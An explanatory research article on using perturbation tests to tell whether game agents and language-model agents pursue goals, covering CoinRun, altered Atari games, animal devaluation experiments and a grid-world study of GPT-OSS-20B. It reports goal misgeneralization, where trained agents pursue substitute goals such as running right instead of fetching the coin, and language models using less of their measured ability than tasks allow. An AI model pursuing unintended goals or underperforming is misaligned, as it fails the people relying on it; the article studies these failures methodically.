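# Can perturbation tests from game reinforcement learning show whether language-model agents pursue goals?

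## What is a perturbation test, and what did it show about agents trained on games?

A perturbation test compares an agent's behaviour before and after a controlled change to its game. The agent is whatever chooses the moves, usually a computer program that has learned to play. An agent that wins a treasure-hunting game every time may be pursuing the treasure, or it may be repeating moves that happen to end there. Researchers can move the treasure to find out which. They developed these tests on agents that learned video games by reinforcement learning, and now run similar tests on language models that play games, where the results are harder to interpret.

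### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, picks an action and sometimes receives a reward, which is a number that the designers attach to certain events. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a platform game called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level full of obstacles, and the only reward comes from touching a coin at the far right. Each run of the game, called an episode, ends when the character dies, touches the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps.

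The agent's policy determines how likely it is to choose each available move in each situation. Training shifts the policy towards behaviour that has brought more total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which often takes the screen's pixels as input. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The designers know what they rewarded, but they cannot tell just by inspecting the trained network which features of the screen its choices depend on.

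### Changing the layout, the rules or the start

For example, a mouse might be trained on a five-by-five grid where it always starts in the bottom-left corner and the cheese is always on the centre square. After a while, the mouse goes up twice, then right twice, and eats the cheese. At least three policies produce that path: go to the cheese, go to the centre square, or press up, up, right, right.

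A *layout perturbation* changes where things are. If the cheese is moved to the top-left corner, only the cheese-seeking mouse finds it. A *start-state perturbation* changes where the agent begins. If the cheese is back in the centre and the mouse starts in the bottom-right corner, the mouse following the fixed sequence runs into the right-hand wall, while the other two still reach the cheese. A *rule perturbation* changes how the game works. If the up and down buttons swap effects, even the cheese-seeking mouse pushes against the bottom wall, unless it notices that its moves are going wrong and corrects them. So a failure after a rule change can mean either that the agent doesn't know the new rule or that it lacks a goal.

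*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early start-state test in Amidar, an Atari maze game. The experimenters placed the player on a random free tile, away from any enemy, where no training episode had begun. The broader term "perturbation test" can also refer to visual changes. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for recolouring parts of the screen in Breakout, which changes the game's appearance but not its layout, rules or starting position.

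### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned CoinRun into a layout test. Their agents trained on levels that a program generated afresh, with varied obstacles and enemies, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end next to a wall. For the test they moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles competently. They also generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The paper's name for this is goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but behaves as if it were maximising something other than the reward it trained on. (An agent that fell into the first pit would have shown a lack of ability, and nothing about its goal.)

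Counting collected coins would have hidden the result, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a replication in which the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may simply reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues dealt with the same problem by working out how often a policy would bump into the coin if the coin were invisible to it.

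Two descriptions fitted the agent's behaviour: it was moving right, or it was going to the wall at the end. The team made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 runs that reached it, the agent went through and kept going, which fits the first description. But the critic, the part of the same trained system that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Running through the wall and continuing is rather weak evidence of any goal, because it could equally be a habit.

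Agents in the paper's other games learned other substitutes for the intended goal. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper-right corner of a maze kept going to that corner. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game that rewarded opening chests, an agent trained with scarce keys went out of its way to collect every key, even when there were twice as many keys as chests.

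Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, argue that training fails to correct this mistake because it rarely penalises it. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy can be perfect by the substitute goal and still do badly by the intended one, as when the cheese lies away from the corner. Suppose the total reward of an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training. An agent that pursues the substitute goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels, so on average it loses at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore settle on the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε.

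In CoinRun, α was zero. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent go to them anywhere in the level.

### Atari games made easier

Atari games are the field's most widely used benchmark, and by 2020 the best agents had passed human scores on all of them. The games' source code is not public, so in *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Their first release had 50 variations of 16 games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) had more than 220 variations and tested a range of well-known algorithms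 on 32 of them, across 17 games, with no further training.

The clearest case is Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle indicates the ball's height nearly as well as the ball itself does. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that agents learn to use the opponent's paddle this way. The paddle is then a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts success in training and that the agent follows instead of the intended goal. Neither the agents' scores nor importance maps revealed the shortcut. Importance maps highlight the parts of the screen that affect a decision, but here they highlighted the ball along with both paddles.

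The only change in the "lazy enemy" variation is that the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball travels towards the agent. The score of DQN, the algorithm that in 2015 first learned many Atari games from pixels, fell from 19 to −15 on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents can learn to play the variation well. PPO, another standard algorithm, scored 18.1 on it when Delfosse and colleagues trained it on the variation directly, compared with −12.6 when it had trained only on the original game.

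Games score on different scales, so Blüml and colleagues measure each agent against random play:

change = [(altered score − random score in altered game) − (original score − random score in original game)] ÷ |original score − random score in original game|

Random play in Pong earns about −20.6 in both versions. For DQN the formula gives (5.6 − 39.6) ÷ 39.6, a loss of roughly 86%. IMPALA, which has a more elaborate network and gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, went only from 9 to 6, a loss of about 10%. Some of the other results, as average scores before and after the change:

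| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent's paddle freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

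Every type of agent scored lower overall on the variations. IMPALA held up best among the agents that work from pixels, and its average across the variations stayed above the level of professional game testers. But it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. SCoBots, which receive a list of objects instead of pixels and choose actions with a decision tree, lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of those 15 games.

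Most of these changes deliberately make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If an agent scores lower on a harder game, the added difficulty may be the whole explanation, since a person who understood what to do would also score lower. But an agent that pursues the intended goal, and could reach it before, should do at least as well once the obstacles are gone. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars stand still, the chicken only has to walk, so difficulty cannot explain why PPO fell from 31 crossings to 8.

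The study included people to check whether the changes really were simplifications, and the final analysis covered 128 of them. Each person practised one of the 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15 and then played one variation for 15 more. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, mostly by a lot. They were slightly lower in BankHeist, where the change adds police cars, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man.

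The comparison somewhat favors the humans. They always played the variation last, after more practice, and they were beginners with plenty of room to improve (their score of −15 in Pong is not far above random play). Freeway players also read a description page that included the line "All cars are stopped", whereas the agents had only the pixels.

The drops also don't all have the same cause. In Breakout, the cause is presumably perception, since a network trained without red balls may fail to detect one, whatever its goal. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys as well as by climbing to a stranded joey, so removing the monkeys removes much of the reward that shaped the agent. In the experiments of Delfosse and colleagues, PPO scored zero on that variation even after training on it, which suggests that the algorithm never learned to climb to the joey. Pong is better evidence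 because the experimenters disabled a specific suspected shortcut, changed little else, and showed that an agent could still learn the game.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote the games from scratch and trained PPO agents on 15 of them. Scores again fell under most changes, including simplifications. They caution that some modifications alter the objective or the best strategy, which makes a drop in score ambiguous.

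### A different kind of player

A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. When the model is in use, its weights stay fixed and it works from its *context*, the text and sometimes images in its current input. It can still pick up a rule or pattern from the context and act on it, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Many recent models also go through outcome-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on whether the final result is right, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. A *language-model agent* is a language model run in a loop by software called the *harness*. The harness gives the model a description of the situation, takes an action from its reply, carries out the action and then describes the new situation.

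The Atari agents had no information about Pong before they trained on it, but a language model's training text very likely included descriptions of Pong, mazes, chess openings and keys that open doors. This may help the model succeed where the Atari agents failed, since it doesn't need rewards to learn that a stationary car is harmless. Delfosse and colleagues propose using their altered games to test whether such common sense carries over. The training text may also mislead the model, if it plays the version described there instead of the one it is given. Experimenters also have less control over what the model has trained on. They chose the position of every coin in the CoinRun agent's training, but nobody has a comparable inventory of the games in a pretraining corpus.

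A language model can also read, so an experimenter can announce a change in one sentence, as the Freeway page did for the human players. If the model then succeeds, that may show only that it follows instructions. *AtariBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models that take both images and text play Atari games, found that a brief instruction about survival can change both how a model plays and what it scores.

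The agents in the HackAtari experiments had fixed weights and saw only the last four frames of the game, so they had almost no chance to learn anything new during the test. A language-model agent may have the whole episode in its context. It can bump into the bottom wall twice, work out that the buttons have been swapped, and go on to the cheese without further training. Its behaviour after a change then depends on both its original goal and what it has worked out during the episode, and the final score reflects both.

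## What result would separate goal pursuit from other explanations?

A result supports goal pursuit over a rival explanation only if it is more probable when the agent is pursuing the goal than when the rival explanation is true. The likelihood ratio compares these probabilities by dividing the first by the second.

In an invented example, an experimenter moves the target in a maze game, and the agent heads for the new position. An agent that pursues the target would do this 90% of the time and get lost otherwise. An agent that repeats a memorised route would do it 20% of the time, because the old route sometimes leads the right way. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of goal pursuit is now about 82%.

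Now suppose the agent is a language model, and the rival explanation is that it reads the prompt and does what such games usually require. Maze games usually require the player to go to the target, so under this explanation the agent would also go there 85% of the time. The ratio drops to 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, and the probability of goal pursuit rises only from 50% to 51%. Ten independent runs that all went to the target would give a ratio of only about 1.8, and ten runs of one model on nearly identical prompts are hardly independent.

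The 90% figure also depends on the agent being able to find its way around the changed maze. If the maze is so confusing that an agent pursuing the target would head for it only 25% of the time, success favours goal pursuit over the memorised route by a ratio of only 1.25, and failure is almost no evidence either way. Experimenters can guard against this with a *capability control*, a separate check that the agent could do the task if it tried, such as asking it to write out a path to a named square in the changed maze.

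### Acting differently when consequences change

An experimenter needs a definition of goal pursuit to work out what it predicts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would pick another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would do nothing different in a wider pipe.

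Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips to the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the mouse instead slips 75% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should choose left. It should also choose left if only the cheese's usual location changes, from right to left. If both things change at once, right is best again. A mouse that goes right out of habit would differ from the cheese-seeking mouse when only one thing changes, but both would choose right in the other two situations.

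The same method can show which goals the mouse pursues for their own sake. The experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then changes the ice. If the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, it was pursuing a position only to get cheese.

The mouse has to know about the changes, though, whether from repeated trials or some other source. By this definition most trained game agents are not agents, because a frozen policy does not change when the game does. The training process does qualify, since training in the altered game would have produced a different policy. A language-model agent is harder to classify, because it can adapt with its weights frozen. Adapting would satisfy the definition without ruling out every other explanation, because a model that does whatever such games usually require can also adapt, at least to changes that its training text covers.

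Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but they assume that agents choose the best available policy after every change and that the experimenter can impose any relationship between the variables. Language models make mistakes, so a model that fails to adapt to a change may still have the goal.

### Goals and habits in animals

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats pressing levers for food. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* calls an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the consequences. Either can make a rat press the lever, so to tell them apart, researchers change the value of the food or the connection between pressing and food.

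*Outcome devaluation* changes the value of an action's outcome. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats learned two actions, one that earned grain pellets and one that earned sucrose pellets. They then got free access to 15 grams of one food for an hour, followed by ten minutes in which both actions were available but neither produced anything. A rat that acts for the outcome should favour the action that used to earn the other food, while a rat acting from habit has no reason to change. Afterwards the experimenters offered both foods freely to check that the rats had lost interest in the one they had filled up on.

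*Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) illustrates why the test has to run without rewards. It describes an experiment in which rats learned which of two levers to press in response to each signal. The experimenters then gave some of the rats lithium chloride, which makes animals ill, to put them off the sucrose pellets they had been earning. These rats pressed as much as the untreated ones while no pellets were available, but pressed less once the pellets came back. A rewarded test alone would have suggested that they had been sensitive to the pellets' value all along, when they had apparently adjusted only after encountering the pellets again. The same difficulty arises when a language-model agent changes course halfway through an episode.

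*Contingency degradation* weakens the connection between the action and the food without changing how attractive the food is, for instance by delivering as much food when the rat doesn't press the lever as when it does. *The three principles of action* describes a harsher version in which pressing the lever stops the food. A goal-directed rat should stop pressing, while a habitual one should continue. The nearest equivalent in a game is a rule perturbation.

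Animals show both kinds of behaviour. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for than after drinking a different one. They had drunk similar amounts in both cases, so a general lack of appetite can't explain the difference. Animals with extensive training often keep working for a devalued food, as Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) describe in their review, *Navigation through the complex world*.

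An agent can also use a strategy between habit and full planning. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) discusses the successor representation, a stored map of which places an agent can expect to visit from where it is, kept separately from how much each place is worth. If the food in one room of a maze loses its value, an agent with such a map can avoid the room at once. If someone blocks the door to the room, the map still predicts that the agent will get there, and the agent has to relearn the map before it behaves sensibly. A planner with an accurate model of the maze would handle both changes. So an agent can pass a devaluation test without working out the consequences of its actions afresh, and changing those consequences is the more demanding test.

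Failing a devaluation test isn't conclusive either. *The evaluation of devaluation* reports that people who seemed indifferent to devaluation also rated the supposedly devalued outcome as more appealing than other participants did, so they were probably still pursuing it. In one study the paper discusses, smokers kept working for cigarettes after smoking their fill because they knew they would want more later. With only two possible responses, a random error often looks like a habit, a limitation that *Does time pressure reveal habits?* acknowledges in its own experiments. In a maze with four possible destinations, an agent would be less likely to reach the right one, or the old one, by accident.

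### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the question into a number. On their definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues a particular goal helps to predict what it does. A utility function U represents the goal by giving each outcome a score. For every average score that an agent could achieve, from the worst to the best, they construct a policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. They then choose the one that best predicts the agent's actual policy π, and compare its predictions with those of a model in which every action is equally likely:

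MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ ( log π<sub>U</sub>(action | situation) − log(1 ÷ number of actions) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum is over the agent's decisions, E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what the agent actually does, and the maximum is over the constructed policies π<sub>U</sub>.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best constructed policy also goes towards it 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin flip the figure is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. (So would a mouse that always went away from it, since the measure doesn't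 distinguish seeking from avoiding.)

The score is in effect an average log-likelihood ratio, but it compares goal pursuit only with random behaviour. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that turns right out of habit gets the full 0.69 for pursuing cheese. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the same habit scores zero. The measure can separate the two explanations only if the experiment includes situations where they predict different behaviour.

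Reaching an easy target is also weaker evidence of goal pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the score for optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff, and enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for pursuing the stated goal fell as the region grew, because more policies would have done well anyway. The coin in CoinRun posed a similar problem, since agents often ran into it on their way somewhere else.

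The score depends heavily on which outcomes the utility function can include. If it can include the agent's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because some function always rewards exactly what the agent did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They also note that the score covers only the situations in which the agent was observed, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that only correlate with them.

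### Using the abilities the agent has

Neither approach distinguishes an agent that doesn't pursue a goal from one that tries and isn't very good at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

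Suppose, using invented numbers, that towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, the model measures well enough to average 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.4 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.4 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.7. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

The tests took place in a text environment where the model measures and stacks three, four or five blocks. In the information-gathering task, it has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height, so a careful model measures every block several times. As a capability control, the experimenters asked the model in separate runs only to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it always measured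 that well and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. A third task also required building the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's own and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage would appear as a distraction. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

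The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds per task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the length of the context did not explain the drop in performance. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

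Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the system prompt told it to "really go for it", and shorter ones when the prompt told it that its answer didn't matter. The effect was clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model's towers were well below the height its measuring ability allowed.

The interpretation assumes that the models understand how the subtasks fit together, because otherwise poor planning would look like lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always identified the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The interpretation also assumes that models use more of their ability on the short subtasks than on the long task. If a model performs below its ability on both, the calculation underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. The scores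 may not apply to later models, especially because the team excluded reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies.

### Prompted goals and standing goals

A *prompted goal* is one the agent has only because its instructions state it. A *standing goal* is encoded in the model's weights and appears across prompts and fresh conversations. A model that collects coins because the prompt asks for them has a prompted goal. If it collected coins whatever the prompt asked, that would suggest a standing goal.

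The CoinRun agents received no instructions, so moving the coin could only test what training had put into their weights. Devaluation tests on animals are similar, since a rat isn't instructed to seek sucrose. With a language model, the same change of layout usually tests a prompted goal, because the prompt names the target. Announcing that the target is now worthless doesn't solve this problem, because the announcement works as a new instruction.

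Everitt and colleagues measured only the goals given in the prompt. They point out that training may have given the models other objectives, such as keeping their outputs short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A low score could come from such an objective, which the formula leaves out.

Kenton and colleagues' definition and MacDermott and colleagues' measure can apply to either type of goal, depending on what the experimenter varies. For agents that take instructions, MacDermott and colleagues recommend letting the utility function depend on the instruction. Suppose a model fetches a coin or a gem, whichever the prompt names. Its behavior looks inconsistent if the utility function rewards only coins, but predictable if the function rewards fetching the named object. If the model keeps following instructions across prompts, following instructions is arguably a standing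 goal itself. Any other standing goal would have to show up in behavior that stays the same when the experimenter changes the instructions or leaves the goal out of them.

### When behaviour can't identify the goal

Even a perfect series of tests may leave several goals possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. One reason it can fail, according to Amin and Singh (2016) in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that some reward functions are equivalent in every environment. For example, doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the best behaviour. Experiments also cannot rule out a constant reward, because an agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any action and might happen to act exactly like one that wants the target.

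The other reason is that the experimenter hasn't yet tried the right environment. In Amin and Singh's grid-world example, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x, which sometimes leads through square y. Its only reward may be at x, or y may also be slightly rewarding. Rearranging the walls distinguishes these explanations. In one layout the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too, and in another it chooses y, four steps away, over x, eleven steps away.

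If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, the number of experiments needed to identify the agent's reward function grows only with the logarithm of d ÷ ε, where d is the number of states and ε the acceptable error. The procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. It then offers each other state against a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds to measure how much the agent values that state. This assumes that the agent acts optimally, that its reward function never changes, and that the experimenter can see what it would do in every state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that identifying a reward requires observations from at least two sufficiently different environments, or of a single expert that adapts while its environment changes.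 These results support the idea behind perturbation tests, but language-model agents don't meet the conditions, because they don't act optimally and a change in the game's description may change their goal along with the environment.

Even if an observer knows what an agent is trying to maximise, the agent's beliefs may also make its behaviour in a new environment unpredictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines this problem for an agent that has a model of the world, chooses whatever that model rates best, and is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it trained. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and doctors consider using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier observations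 equally well. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past choices which model it has learned, so its choice of treatment for these patients is unpredictable.

Observing an agent in several environments narrows the range of choices it might make, and sometimes lets the observer rule an action out. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action from its past behaviour. The same is true if the observer doesn't know the goal and can't assume any link between it and the reward seen in training. In a perturbation test, the experimenter doesn't know the goal, so a surprising move after a change may come from an unexpected goal or from an ordinary goal combined with a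 mistaken belief about the new game.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is a definite goal to find. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. Each added condition describes a slightly different goal, and they see no general way to decide which description is correct. They also object that in a maze without cheese, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't distinguish aimless wandering from pursuit. They accept that the measure gives every policy in that maze a score of zero, but argue that this doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, and is not an objective property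 of the system.

This is less damaging to a likelihood ratio than to an absolute score, because the ratio compares only two specified explanations. But the experimenter has to specify them in enough detail. An agent that follows a coin to a new corner may be pursuing coins or whatever object the prompt mentioned last, and moving the coin again will not distinguish between these explanations.

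## What happened when a language-model agent's grid world was rearranged?

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible, and then rearranged the grid. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so it writes out reasoning before it answers. OpenAI has published its weights, so researchers can also examine its internal workings.

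The model received each grid as text, with one token (the unit in which it reads text) per cell: # for a wall, A for the agent, G for the goal. It answered UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT, and the harness moved the agent and sent back the new grid without listing the earlier moves. The team showed the model the whole grid because language models did badly when they had to explore. When unseen cells were hidden, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, and even GPT-5.1 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, backtracked needlessly and walked into known dead ends.

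The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells on each side and had one of six wall densities, from an open room (0) to a maze without loops (1). For each combination of size and density, the team generated 10 random grids and had the model attempt each one 10 times, for a total of 300 grids and 3,000 runs. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had made one and a half times as many moves as the shortest path required.

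### Scoring each move

The A* search algorithm found the shortest paths to the goal. A move counted as correct if it lay on any shortest path from the agent's current square, so an early mistake did not make later moves wrong. The model's accuracy fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. It also fell as the distance to the goal grew.

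Part of the decline would occur even if the agent moved at random. In an open room two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, while in a maze without loops only one does, so random moves would score about 50% in the room and 25% in the maze. The team also set the model's reasoning effort to "low", because at higher settings it did not finish reasoning about the harder grids even with 10,000 tokens. Still, one would expect more errors on harder grids from an agent with limited ability that tries to reach its goal, which was given in the prompt throughout.

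### Changes that keep the difficulty constant

Arghal and colleagues then made four changes that preserve the grid's size, its wall density and the length of the shortest path, so that a harder maze couldn't explain a lower score. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (turning rows into columns), or swapped the agent's starting square with the goal. The swap is both a layout and a start-state perturbation, while the other three change the whole layout, including where the agent begins.

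None of the changes had a significant effect on any measure across the 300 pairs of grids. The p-values for accuracy ranged from 0.179 for the swap to 0.838 for rotation, and those for the share of runs that reached the goal ranged from 0.311 for rotation to 0.949 for transposition. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model responds to task-relevant information and not to incidental properties of particular grids.

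But a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two conditions are the same. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, a real difference can also produce one if the sample is too small or the data vary too much. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends deciding beforehand which differences would be too small to matter, then testing whether the true difference falls within that range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change of less than three percentage points in accuracy wouldn't matter, and that the measured drop after rotation is one point. If the standard error is one point, the 90% confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 0.6, and the experimenter can call the conditions equivalent. If the standard error is two points, the interval runs from −4.3 to 2.3, which is too wide to show equivalence. Neither result differs significantly from zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026),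 which examines what language models can report about their own computation, uses a variant of this procedure that gives the tightest bounds the data support.

Arghal and colleagues report no such bounds, but their largest standardised effect was only 0.109, so a collapse like that of the Atari agents is very unlikely. They were right to compare grids rather than individual runs, because counting repeated runs as independent would understate the error. The software library *evalci* (2026) is partly designed to prevent that mistake.

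A more serious problem is that averages can hide a bias. If the model tended to go right, reflecting a grid from left to right would make it do worse where the goal had been on the right and better where the goal had been on the left. If the generator placed starts and goals without a preferred direction, these changes would cancel and the test would find no effect. GPT-OSS-20B may well have such a bias. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares some of the team, reports runs in which the model had to choose before it had reasoned. Where it would eventually go right, it already gave RIGHT an average probability of 66%, but where it would eventually go up, it gave UP only 14%. These figures come from a different set of runs, and reasoning may correct the bias, but the paired test could not have revealed any bias that remained.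 It would be better to measure how much performance changed in each grid, whether it rose or fell, and compare that with the change between two batches of runs on the same unaltered grid.

The changes also had less to disrupt here than in CoinRun, where moving the coin broke a pattern that the agents had learned in training. Nobody trained GPT-OSS-20B on this set of grids, and its prompt contained only the current one, so a rotated random maze is just another random maze to it. The four changes therefore test whether the model navigates about equally well, on average, in mazes of different orientations. Any agent that can read the grid and follow the instruction should do that, so the result gives little reason to prefer one account of the model's goal over another.

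### A key with nothing to unlock

The experiments with keys are more informative because a key might compete with the goal. The agent picks up a key automatically by entering its square. In one type of grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent needed the key. A second type had a key but no door. A third had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The team also ran the model on versions of this third grid that were identical except that they had no key. They planned 100 runs of each kind, with a limit of 30 moves.

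| | Key needed | Key useless | Two paths, key on one | Two paths, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Correct moves | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that collected the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

The model's perfect record with the locked door shows that it can carry out a plan with an intermediate step. It didn't have to come up with the plan, because the prompt explained that K opens D and that the agent must fetch the key first if a door blocks its path.

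When the key was useless, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, an association it presumably picked up from its training text, and that the stated goal doesn't always override this. The prompt is another possible cause. It described keys and doors at length even when the grid had no door, and it included a note marked "Important" about picking up the key. That emphasis alone might have drawn the model towards the key. Running the same grids without the explanation of keys would help to separate these accounts.

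Both percentages also need a baseline. If the key lay on a shortest path, the agent could collect it without a detour, so the 17% should be compared with how often the agent crosses that square when it is empty. The 75% depends on where the key and the goal are relative to the agent. In open space, if the goal is up and to the right and the key is down and to the left, every wrong move that changes the agent's position goes towards the key, but hardly any do if the key is close to the goal. Wrong moves were also rare. If runs averaged ten moves, which is only a guess, 100 runs would contain about 28 wrong moves, probably concentrated in a few runs.

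The paper and its appendix give neither baseline. However, Arghal and colleagues have released the runs from the grids with a locked door and those with a useless key. Other researchers could use the useless-key runs to work out how often the key lay on a shortest path and how many of the available wrong moves led towards it.

For the grids with two paths, the team ran the right control but didn't report how often the model took the same path when there was no key on it. If it did so half the time, the key raised the share by 17 percentage points, but if it did so 65% of the time, perhaps because of a bias toward certain directions, the key made almost no difference. The team reported that routes with and without the key had an average overlap of 65.6%, measured as the squares visited in both runs divided by the squares visited in either. Two runs without a key would also differ whenever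 the model chose different paths, so this figure needs a baseline too.

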